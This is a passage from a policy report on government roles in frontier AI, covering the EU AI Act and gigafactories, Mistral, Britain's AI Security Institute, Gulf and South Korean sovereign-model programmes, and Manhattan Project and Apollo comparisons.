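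The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of compute carries "systemic risk", roughly the potential to do serious harm across the EU, and it places stricter duties on the developer. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, including by attacking its safeguards, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties also apply to open models. A developer can argue that its model does not carry systemic risk, and the Commission can add models below the threshold that it considers as risky.

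Because the threshold is public, a company can tell before training whether the rules will apply, which it cannot do with the classified American threshold. But a fixed number goes out of date. The highest estimate of GPT-6 Astra's training compute is about 94 times the threshold, and as compute gets cheaper, more models far behind the frontier will exceed it. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

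The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order changes and take a model off the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and companies can challenge them in the EU's courts. The Act names the authority, states its powers and provides an appeal, which covers much of what the American senators asked for in their August letter. Companies do not need the Commission's permission under the Act to release a model. Most leading labs have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply, though Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

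The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. So it would not have settled a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon. A European defence ministry could also demand "all lawful uses", and the supplier would have to rely on its contract.

The EU has been less consistent about the rest of the Act. Rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and in 2026 the Parliament and the member states both backed moving the date to December 2027 for most of these uses and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. They also supported giving existing systems a few more months to start marking AI-generated content. The duties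 on makers of general-purpose models stayed in place. Many companies welcomed the delay, but it weakened the best argument for setting rules in advance, that companies can plan around them.

### AI factories and gigafactories

The EU also pays for computing power through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which it runs with 38 participating states. EuroHPC has put 12 supercomputers into service, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). It has also set up "AI factories" around such machines. These offer free computing time and support to start-ups and small companies, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories*. There are 19 of them in 16 countries, and EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the investment at €2.6 billion. The most powerful machine, JUPITER in Germany, has the computing capacity of about 24,000 Nvidia H100s,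 a 2022 chip that is the usual unit for such comparisons.

The planned "gigafactories" would be several times larger. The first plan, which Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Built for Purpose?* (2025) summarises, was for five sites with the equivalent of at least 100,000 H100s each. The call for bids that opened in July 2026 allows up to seven, but most of them can be smaller. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) sets these terms:

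| | Medium sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum capacity at first (H100 equivalents) | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum capacity after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per site, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per site, expansion | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

National governments must at least match the EU's contribution, which brings the public total to about €10 billion. Much of this money is uncertain. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU has committed only €1 billion, and the other €4 billion of its share depends on its post-2027 budget, which it has not yet adopted.

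A consortium of companies and investors has to build and run each site, at an estimated cost of at least €4–5 billion. The EU and the governments promise to buy computing time rather than the site itself, and the EU's share of those purchases can't exceed 17% of what the consortium spends on computing equipment. The lead member of the consortium must be under European control, and a public board has to approve any major change of ownership.

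This makes the state an early customer of the gigafactories, but the state does not choose which models they will train. The gigafactories are therefore not a government-led AI megaproject, and they have little in common with proposals for a "CERN for AI", a public laboratory that European countries would run together. Even if all seven sites succeed, that will not show that a European government can build a frontier model.

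The aim is sovereign AI, meaning models or computing capacity that governments can keep under their own control. Europe has good reason to want this, since an American order cut European customers off from Fable 5 for 18 days in June. But the gigafactories would solve only part of the problem. Consortia will probably fill them with American chips, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure the supply, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026). The tender also lets large American cloud companies rent capacity and run their own services on it, outside most of the sovereignty rules. Open Future argues that the programme is supposed to reduce the dominance of these same companies.

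### The bids so far

No gigafactory exists yet. Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no offers. Bidders in a large tender rarely submit three weeks early, so the lack of offers is weak evidence of low interest. A second postponement is better evidence of a problem. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the deadline for the medium sites to 4 February 2027 because some governments had not finished their budget procedures, and so were not ready to pay for the sites they wanted.

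Some companies are interested. Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, names Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton as partners in one bid. Lockwood's notes on the competing consortia list a Spanish group led by Telefónica and a French one, AION, led by the cloud company Scaleway. AION wants to eventually have the equivalent of 288,000 H100s, nearly three times the minimum for a large site, though the EU would not pay it extra for the additional chips.

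### One gigafactory and one American site

Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio had the equivalent of about 760,000 H100s at the end of May 2026. That is 19 times the minimum for the first phase of a large gigafactory, and more than seven times the minimum after its expansion. Epoch's estimates rest partly on satellite images and could be well off, but no plausible error would close a gap of this size. All seven gigafactories together would have to provide only 600,000 H100 equivalents.

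The gap in speed is as large. The EU published its plan in April 2025 but did not ask for bids until July 2026. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gives mid-2028 as the target for starting operations. Epoch AI's records for Colossus 2, a site belonging to Elon Musk's AI company, show no working chips in February 2025 and the equivalent of 560,000 H100s in April 2026. Meta expects to have a site with the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028.

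A gigafactory would still be useful. Running at 40% of their peak speed, 100,000 H100s could reach the AI Act's compute threshold in about three days and match the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra in about nine months. A European lab could train a respectable model at a gigafactory if the other customers gave up their share of the machine for most of a year, but the tender asks consortia only to make their best efforts to free up capacity for very large training runs. By 2029, when the first expansions might be finished, a model on the scale of GPT-6 Astra will also be several years old.

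### Mistral

Mistral is the most obvious customer for such a site. Three French researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded the Paris company in April 2023. It is the EU's best-known developer of general-purpose models and publishes the weights of many of them.

Private investors own most of Mistral. In September 2025 the company raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, put in €1.3 billion and became the largest shareholder outside the founding team, with about 11%. Nvidia and several American venture capital firms also own shares. The French state has a small stake through Bpifrance, its public investment bank, which has backed Mistral since the first funding round.

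The state has helped Mistral in other ways too. President Macron has urged people on television to use its chatbot, and Bpifrance joined Mistral, Nvidia and an Emirati fund in planning a very large data centre campus near Paris. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that lets the French military and several public research bodies use Mistral's models. The models run on French infrastructure, and the ministry can have them adapted with its own data. Mistral also works with Helsing, a German company that makes military drones and software. None of this has led to a public dispute like Anthropic's, perhaps partly because a ministry that runs a model on its own machines depends less on the supplier, and partly because Mistral has fewer objections to military work.

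France has also defended Mistral in Brussels. While the EU was negotiating the AI Act in late 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and owned shares in it, also lobbied against them. Evans would call this embeddedness without much autonomy, in which officials know a firm well and start to see its interests as the country's. Bpifrance's stake in Mistral was too small to explain France's position. France wanted a national champion and would probably have opposed the rules without owning any shares. The other governments and the Parliament kept the rules, which suggests that a law made by 27 countries is harder for one company to capture.

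All this support has not brought Mistral near the frontier. None of the models whose weights it had published by October 2026 scored above 32 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the leading model scored 58.

The difference in money is even larger. The whole €1.7 billion is less than three weeks of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at its recent rate, and less than a tenth of what DeepSeek raised in its two funding rounds in 2026. In March 2026 Mistral borrowed $830 million for a data centre south of Paris with 13,800 Nvidia chips and 44 megawatts of power. The largest American site can supply 1,037 megawatts to its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

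### Britain

Britain left the EU before the AI Act and has no equivalent law. Its main instrument is the AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The institute tests frontier models, often before release, but only with the labs' agreement, and it can't demand a model or delay a launch. It has still gained a good deal of access by being competent and publishing many of its results. In April 2026, for example, it reported that Anthropic's Mythos had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in three out of ten attempts. Such a test gives a lab a skilled outside opinion on whether its model is dangerous, which it might not get from filling in a regulator's form.

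The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but the government has not introduced a bill. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he wants international principles to come before a domestic law, although a parliamentary committee asked for a bill in September. This order makes some sense because most of the labs are in America and Britain is a small part of their market. But the principles would not be binding, and if a lab stopped cooperating next year, the institute would have no legal way to make it resume.

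### Does regulation explain the lag?

The AI Act can't be the main cause of Europe's weakness in AI, although many technology executives blame Europe's rules for it. By the time the Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, almost three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the American labs were already far ahead. Those duties also apply to the American labs when they sell in Europe. Companies may have held back because they expected the Act, but that could explain only the last few years of a gap that started earlier.

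Older laws give stronger evidence that regulation holds companies back. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) found that about a third of the apps on Google's app store disappeared after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Such rules do seem to discourage small developers. They less clearly determine who builds frontier models, since a company that can spend billions of euros on chips can also afford lawyers to help it comply. Regulation also doesn't easily explain the situation in Britain, which has no AI Act but no independent frontier lab either. Its best candidate, DeepMind, sold itself to Google in 2014, largely to get the computing power and money it needed.

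That suggests Europe's labs are short of capital. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that the EU raised only 5% of the world's venture capital, compared with 52% for the United States. American labs can also draw on the profits of Google, Microsoft and Amazon, while Europe has no technology company of that size to fund its labs.

Energy prices matter less than they seem to. Draghi found that European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. An H100 with its cooling and other equipment uses about 1.4 kilowatts, so an extra 10 cents per kilowatt-hour adds roughly €1,200 a year to the cost of running it. The chip and its share of the server and network cost perhaps €40,000, or €10,000 a year over four years. Expensive power raises the total cost by around a tenth, which is not decisive, and a European lab can rent chips where power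 is cheaper. Waiting years for a grid connection probably does more damage than the price.

Market size is harder to separate from capital, because investors know that a European AI company has more trouble selling across the continent than an American one has selling at home. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that barriers between EU countries were equivalent to a tariff of 44% on goods and 110% on services. Open Future similarly warns that the gigafactories' operators may have to rely on American customers because there is not enough European demand.

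The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) reports that Portugal wants a gigafactory at the port of Sines, with up to €200 million of national money, and that the head of the Luso-German chamber of commerce says German investors are worried about bureaucracy. Sines already has a large private data centre, which the British company Nscale operates for Microsoft. Epoch AI estimates that it had the equivalent of 32,000 H100s in April 2026 and projects 470,000 by September 2027, more than four times the minimum for a large gigafactory. Even though this data centre is subject to European law and buys European electricity, it is going ahead because a customer with enough money has promised to use it.

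Regulation is still part of the explanation, since it makes Europe less attractive to investors and slows projects that the EU wants, such as the gigafactories, whose tender runs to more than 130 pages. But repealing the AI Act would not give Mistral a customer like Microsoft or tens of billions of euros to spend on chips. If European governments want a frontier lab, they would do better to start with a single market for capital and services, which Draghi also recommended and which they could create without changing their view of how dangerous AI is.

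## The Emirates, Saudi Arabia and South Korea: models built with state backing

The governments of the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and South Korea have backed particular models, through a state laboratory, companies with state investors and a national contest. Europe's gigafactories, by contrast, would leave the choice of model to whoever rents the machines. These three countries' efforts are the closest current tests of whether a state can get a strong model built.

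### The Emirates

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government laboratory in Abu Dhabi, published Falcon 40B in May 2023. The model topped the best-known public ranking of open-weight models. Falcon 180B followed in September. TII trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips rented from Amazon. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token), the training took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a fifth of the common estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model of the time.

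TII, a state laboratory, built one of the best open-weight models in the world, Falcon 180B, though it was not a frontier model. TII didn't keep that position for long. The Falcon models it released in 2024 and 2025 had at most 34 billion parameters, and GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute is about 250 times that of Falcon 180B.

G42 is the Emirates' main commercial AI company. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. Microsoft and Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, each own part of G42. The company mostly builds data centres, but it has also worked on models with a state-funded AI university in Abu Dhabi. They released Jais, an Arabic and English model, in 2023, and K2 Think, a reasoning model, in 2025. K2 Think was a fine-tuned version of an open model from China's Alibaba. The university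 then trained K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model, from scratch.

G42 and Mubadala founded the investment company MGX in 2024, and Sheikh Tahnoon chairs it too. MGX has bought shares in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, so the Emirates has a financial interest in three American frontier labs, while the US government owns no part of any of them. Evans warned about officials who know firms but can't look beyond the firms' interests. In Abu Dhabi, one official chairs both G42 and MGX, so it is hard to separate the company's interests from the state's.

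### Saudi Arabia

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched Humain in May 2025 and chairs it. The Public Investment Fund, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, owns the company. Humain took over Allam, an Arabic model that the Saudi data authority had begun. The authority's researchers had built several early versions on Meta's Llama 2. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) reports that Humain has since added a chatbot, computers and business software, and is preparing to sell shares to the public but has set no date.

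Most of Humain's effort goes into data centres. In October 2026 it announced up to 84 megawatts of new capacity with Nvidia chips, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026)). Humain estimates that this means about 27,000 GPUs, the type of chip used for AI, with the first due by the end of the year (EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026)). In November it signed $667 million in financing deals with Infra, the national infrastructure fund (Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026)). Humain also invested about $3 billion in xAI early in 2026.

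If these plans go ahead, an American company will use about 60% of the new capacity. The arrangement may be good business, and Saudi engineers will learn to run very large computers, but it does little for Allam. Humain seems to put renting out data centres ahead of developing models.

### What the Gulf gave for its chips

The Emirates and Saudi Arabia need a licence from Washington to buy advanced American AI chips, and both have made concessions to get one. The Emirati company G42 used to have close ties with Chinese companies. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in April 2024, G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment and sold its shares in Chinese firms, including ByteDance. "We cannot work with both sides," its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times*. Microsoft's president joined G42's board, and the American and Emirati governments both received assurances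 about security.

The larger bargain came in May 2025, when President Trump visited the Gulf. G42 would build a campus in Abu Dhabi with up to 5 gigawatts of power, largely for American companies, and OpenAI and its partners would take 1 gigawatt. In return, the Emirates promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those at home. The Emirates had already pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the American economy over ten years, and Saudi Arabia pledged $600 billion. It is hard to know how much of this money was payment for chips, since both governments also wanted weapons and goodwill and would have invested a good deal in America anyway.

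The licences took another six months. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, under strict security and reporting conditions. Humain's chief executive had reportedly ruled out buying from Huawei.

The Gulf's AI plans depend on Nvidia almost as much as on the US government. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, describes them as a huge bet on Nvidia, which turmoil at the chipmaker now threatens to complicate. Humain has hedged a little by using AMD chips, which already serve its customers, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). That would help if Nvidia had trouble delivering, but AMD is also American and needs the same licences.

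### South Korea's contest

South Korea's science ministry launched a contest in June 2025 to produce a national foundation model, a general-purpose model that Korean companies and public bodies could adapt. The target was at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. The ministry planned to start with five teams and cut them in stages to two by 2027.

In August 2025 the South Korean government chose five teams, led by the cloud business of the internet company Naver, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, the games company spin-off NC AI, and the start-up Upstage. CryptoRank puts the budget at roughly 530 billion won ($383 million), with 450 billion for GPUs, 62.8 billion for data and about 25 billion for recruiting staff. Renting 1,000 GPUs for one team through the end of that year cost 31 billion won, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government Budget Invested in GPUs, Data, and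 Labor Costs*.

The government lent GPUs to LG, NC AI and Upstage, while SK Telecom and Naver had enough to supply the project. The teams also got data that private labs would struggle to collect. The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025) lists shared datasets worth about 10 billion won, some from the National Archives, the statistics office and the patent office. It also lists broadcast video worth another 20 billion won.

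### Naver and the Chinese encoder

The first round turned on what counts as a Korean model. The ministry's guidance, as DigitalToday describes it, asked for a model whose makers had done everything from design to pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. A fine-tuned foreign model did not qualify, however good it was. (The Emirates' K2 Think would have failed.)

Naver had trained its own language model but used a vision encoder, which turns images into numbers the language model can process, from Alibaba's Qwen. An outside analysis found that the encoder's weights were 99.51% similar to Alibaba's, and Naver admitted using Alibaba's encoder (Lee, 2026, *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model*). Naver argued that the encoder was a standard, replaceable part and that it had built the core of the model itself. Critics replied that Alibaba could change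 the licence. The ministry told Asia Business Daily that teams could use open-source parts only if these were "free from external control and interference".

On 15 January 2026 the ministry ranked LG first and eliminated Naver for failing the sovereignty requirement (Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026)). It also eliminated NC AI, though people had expected it to cut only one team (Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026)). The ministry announced that it would recruit another team to fill the gap (The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026)).

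The case against Naver is weaker if sovereignty means freedom from foreign interference. Alibaba can't switch off an encoder that Naver has already downloaded, and a new licence would mostly matter for later versions. But the ministry also wanted to find out whether Korean teams could make every part of a model, which Naver couldn't show with a borrowed encoder. Naver later did what the ministry wanted, perhaps because of the rule. In June, NAVER Cloud's *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026) described the company's own vision encoder, which it had developed with military uses in mind.

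### The second round

Two start-ups, Motif Technologies and Trillion Labs, applied for the vacant place. Naver and NC AI could also have applied but did not. DigitalToday reported in February that Motif had won. Motif got the equivalent of 768 Nvidia B200 GPUs (Asia Business Daily's *Motif And Trillion Labs Apply For Additional Call For 'National AI' Project*) and, like the other teams in the project, about six months to build a model.

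Motif then produced the best-performing model of the four. The ministry said that Motif 3 had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, tenth in the world and higher than any other model from outside the United States and China, including Mistral's. But *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reported that on 18 August the ministry eliminated Motif for weaker usability and advanced the other three companies, LG, SK Telecom and Upstage.

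This could happen because of how the contest was scored. Benchmarks were worth 40 points, expert assessments 35 and user ratings 25. The Artificial Analysis index made up only 25 of the 40 benchmark points, so each point on the index was worth a quarter of a point in the contest. Motif's 16-point lead on the index over LG, which scored 31, was therefore worth about four points in the contest. The top and bottom teams were five points apart in the user ratings, so a team could lose a four-point lead on those ratings alone.

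Motif filed an objection, asking for the detailed scores and whether users had known which company's model they were rating. The ministry replied that the companies had agreed to the criteria in advance (Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*), and the elimination stood. Some people suspected that Motif had tuned its model to the benchmark, but Artificial Analysis told the ministry that it had found no sign of systematic memorisation or overfitting (안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*).

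Dropping the team that had come closest to the world's best models made little sense if the aim was to get within 5% of them, but it is easier to defend if the aim was a model that Korean companies would actually use. The ministry wanted both and held one contest to get them. This is a small warning for any larger state project, where officials would also have to decide what they are selecting for, with far more money at stake.

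### A second, larger project

The ministry was reviewing its contest within weeks of the second round. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had said in August that the evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards". The government said the contest was no longer enough because American and Chinese models had advanced so far. Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker, responded, "What was lacking was our strategy" (quoted in Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). Herald Economy's *2000억 투입하고 재검토하는 ‘독파모’…프런티어 AI 개편 논란* (2026) put the cost so far at around 200 billion won.

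In October the government kept the contest, with a new emphasis on models for particular industries, and announced a separate frontier project. Under the plan described in Nam (2026), *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, the government would spend 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion), with 3.9 trillion for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs and 800 billion for training data. The GPU budget works out to about $290,000 per GPU, so it presumably covers much more than the chips. Companies must match the public investment. The state would take shares, possibly in a new company created for the project, so that the public shares in any returns.

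The companies had asked for something like this. They told the ministry that the country had to pool its resources, and that handing out more GPUs and having teams compete would not close the gap. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said that 1,000 GPUs per team was too few. He also said it was unrealistic to try to compete with American companies on equal terms, and he set a target close to the level of China's best models (안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진*).

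South Korea's plan comes closer to a government-led AI megaproject than anything in Europe or the Gulf. The state has set the goal and would gather the resources, but it has not decided who will direct the work. It plans to call for applicants once parliament passes the 2027 budget and to choose them around February 2027, according to *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026).

Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University says the contest was also meant to produce a frontier model when it began, and that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts that both projects are needed, because companies will prefer the stronger model if the new project succeeds. Both gave their views in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026).

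### How large is the gap?

| Country and developer | Money | Chips | Best model | Artificial Analysis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emirates, TII | Not published | Up to 4,096 A100s (2023) | Falcon series | At most 32 (October) |
| Saudi Arabia, Humain | $667 million in November financing, for infrastructure | About 27,000 GPUs planned, largely for a US customer | Allam | – |
| South Korea, Motif (eliminated) | Part of a 530 billion won ($383 million) state budget | 768 B200s | Motif 3 | 47 (August) |
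| South Korea, Upstage (still in) | Part of the same budget | About 768 B200s, then 1,000 | Solar Open2 | 37 (August) |
| China, Moonshot | Not published | Not published | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 (October) |
| United States, Anthropic | Nearly $10 billion a quarter of its own spending on compute | Not published | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 (October) |

The figure for Falcon is a ceiling. Anyone can download the Falcon models, and no downloadable model scored above 32 in October.

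That ceiling also seems inconsistent with the Korean scores. The teams published the weights of their first-round models, and if they did the same in the second round, a model that scored 37 or 47 in August should have put the maximum above 32 two months later. Artificial Analysis probably made the index harder in between, so Motif 3 did not necessarily match Kimi K3.1 Pro, even though their scores are almost the same.

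Dividing the August scores by October's top score of 58 gives a rough idea of the gap, and one that probably flatters the Korean models. Motif 3 gets to 81% of the leader and the three surviving models to between 53% and 64%. All are well short of 95%. (A percentage of an index score is an odd target in any case, because it doesn't tell anyone how many months or how much compute separate two models.)

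The gap shows that these three governments have not produced a frontier model with what they have spent so far. It doesn't show that a state can't build one, because their budgets are much smaller than those of the leading companies. Anthropic spends as much on compute in about three and a half days as the Korean contest's entire budget. A team running 1,000 B200s at 40% of their peak speed for six months could do about 1.4 × 10^25 operations, roughly one sixty-fifth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

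The new Korean project would narrow the difference but not remove it. Its public funding equals about one month of Anthropic's compute spending, or two months with matching private funds. The project won't begin until March 2027.

Motif's success is the most encouraging evidence here for state support. It used a few hundred borrowed GPUs and beat much larger Korean companies. But Motif was already developing models before it joined the contest, so the state deserves only some of the credit.

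### Sovereign AI and oil concessions

Gulf and Korean officials describe their programmes as sovereign AI. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) argues that this sovereignty has become something foreign companies sell. Nvidia offers governments "AI factories", and other firms offer sovereign clouds and language models. A government that buys them can announce a national achievement while relying on American firms, and the sellers get to define what sovereignty means.

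Yew and colleagues compare this with oil in the twentieth century. Middle Eastern governments signed concessions that gave American and British companies exclusive rights over large areas of land. The governments had their oil industries, but foreigners controlled the technology and much of the territory. Yew and colleagues think buyers of sovereign AI risk similar weaknesses, and suggest measuring how much technology actually passes to the buyer and tracing what happens to the country's data.

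They admit the comparison is imperfect. Oil companies came for something the host country had, whereas AI companies bring their product with them. Oil can also be produced only where it lies, while companies present AI as something any country can develop. But they argue that AI companies may also be extracting something, such as data, while appearing only to supply a product.

A government buying AI is also in a worse position than Saudi Arabia was with oil. Saudi Arabia bought out Aramco's American owners in stages between 1973 and 1980, and the oil was still in the ground when the purchase was complete. A government that seized a data centre would own chips that become outdated within a few years, and it would need Washington's permission to replace them.

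The dependence is more serious at some levels than at others, though. The United States was able to cut foreigners off from Fable 5 within hours because the model ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. A government that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it whatever the developer or Washington decides, and a chip already running in Riyadh will normally keep running if Washington refuses the next licence. So even an imperfect national model protects a country from being cut off that suddenly.

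That is close to the Korean government's reply. Bae argues that the gap between countries with and without frontier AI could become far wider, but that not all the AI used in industry has to be a huge frontier model. He thinks each field needs AI that suits its own limits on cost, speed and security. In a Facebook post he conceded that many Korean workplaces still use Chinese open-weight models, and said the next goal should be models that people choose to use. The Gulf governments have given a more practical answer. They need a foreign supplier and have picked the American one, a position that Peng's remark about the two sides sums up fairly well. They have also bought shares in some of the companies they depend on, though nothing suggests the shares would get them a licence.

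Korea's plans don't remove the dependence either. In June Naver joined an Nvidia-led group that develops open models, and NAVER Cloud (2026) presented this as a step forward for sovereign AI. Nvidia's GPUs account for 83% of the public money for the frontier project. But Nvidia also depends on Korea for the specialised memory in its chips. The Gulf states can bargain with money and energy, which an American lab can find elsewhere more easily than Nvidia can find another source of memory.

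## The Manhattan Project and Apollo

Even South Korea's planned frontier project would spend little compared with the leading American labs. People who want a government to attempt much more usually cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Apollo, which landed Americans on the Moon. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI. A few months later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, cites both statements as examples of a comparison that she thinks is misdirecting policy.

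### One commander, several routes to a bomb

The American bomb effort started slowly. President Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium in October 1939, and its first grant, four months later, was $6,000. *The Manhattan Project*, an official history from the US Energy Department (Gosling, 2010), credits a British report of July 1941 with changing minds in Washington. The report estimated that ten kilograms of the right kind of uranium would make a bomb, and that one could be ready in about two years.

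The Army took charge of construction in the summer of 1942, but its first commander delayed buying a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted at once. On 17 September the Army gave command of the whole project to Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon. Within two days he had acted to get the site and won a higher priority for materials. Groves answered to a small committee and had the president's backing, so he could settle most disputes himself. In October he gave physicists in Chicago a week to choose a reactor design, telling them that even a wrong decision was better than none.

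The hardest problem was producing the fuel. One option was uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so engineers had to separate it by a tiny difference in weight. The other was plutonium, which they had to make from ordinary uranium in a reactor. In May 1942 the scientists in charge could not tell which of four production methods would work best, so they recommended pursuing all four. That November the project dropped the centrifuge and took the other three towards full-scale production, mostly without building the usual pilot plants first.

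This saved time but caused a lot of trouble. At the plant that separated uranium with magnets, the coils shorted out, and Groves had to shut down the first unit in December 1943. A second plant was supposed to force uranium gas through a porous barrier, but nobody could make a good enough barrier. In 1944 Groves added a method the Navy had developed, and used the slightly enriched uranium from one process as the raw material for the next. Both fuels worked in the end, uranium in the Hiroshima bomb and plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb.

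Groves also had priority access to scarce goods. The Manhattan District's history, *General Priorities Program*, lists AAA ratings, the highest wartime priority, among its special authorisations. An AAA rating could put an order ahead of almost everyone else's. When copper was short, the Army borrowed nearly 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind the magnets. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) compares the AAA rating to the president's current powers under the Defense Production Act.

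Private companies built and ran most of the plants. DuPont took on the plutonium work for its costs plus one dollar, partly because critics had accused it of profiteering in the First World War. It gave the government the patents and promised to leave the bomb business afterwards. Many of the Chicago scientists resented becoming DuPont's consultants, but the project needed the company's engineers. When the first large reactor lost power in September 1944, it recovered because DuPont had built it with room for extra fuel.

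### Secrecy and its failures

Secrecy let Groves make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics. Vannevar Bush, the president's science adviser, warned Roosevelt that defending the budget before a congressional committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". The early money therefore came from the president's discretionary funds, and officials turned away members of Congress who asked about the project. Many workers learned what they had been making when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio.

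In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, an essay for the Federation of American Scientists, the historian Alex Wellerstein describes the drawbacks of the project's secrecy. Vannevar Bush had guessed that the bomb would cost $400 million, and it cost about five times as much without any public debate. Scientists had started the work for fear of a German bomb, but Germany never had a serious production programme, and the target became Japan. Fewer than a dozen people discussed how to use the weapon. Secrecy kept the American public from learning about the project, but Soviet spies still got deep into it.

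### Apollo's deadline and its buyer

In May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first person in space, President Kennedy set Apollo's goal of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade. NASA engineers disagreed about how to get there, but in 1962 they chose a single plan, in which a small landing craft would separate from a larger ship in lunar orbit. Unlike Groves, they could choose early, because they understood rockets well enough to compare the options on paper.

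NASA was mainly a buyer, spending roughly 80 to 90% of its budget on contracts. For the Saturn V Moon rocket alone, it had separate suppliers for each of the three stages, the engines and the instruments. American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept* counts more than 250 subcontractors below them. NASA's purchasing transactions rose from about 44,000 in 1960 to almost 300,000 in 1965.

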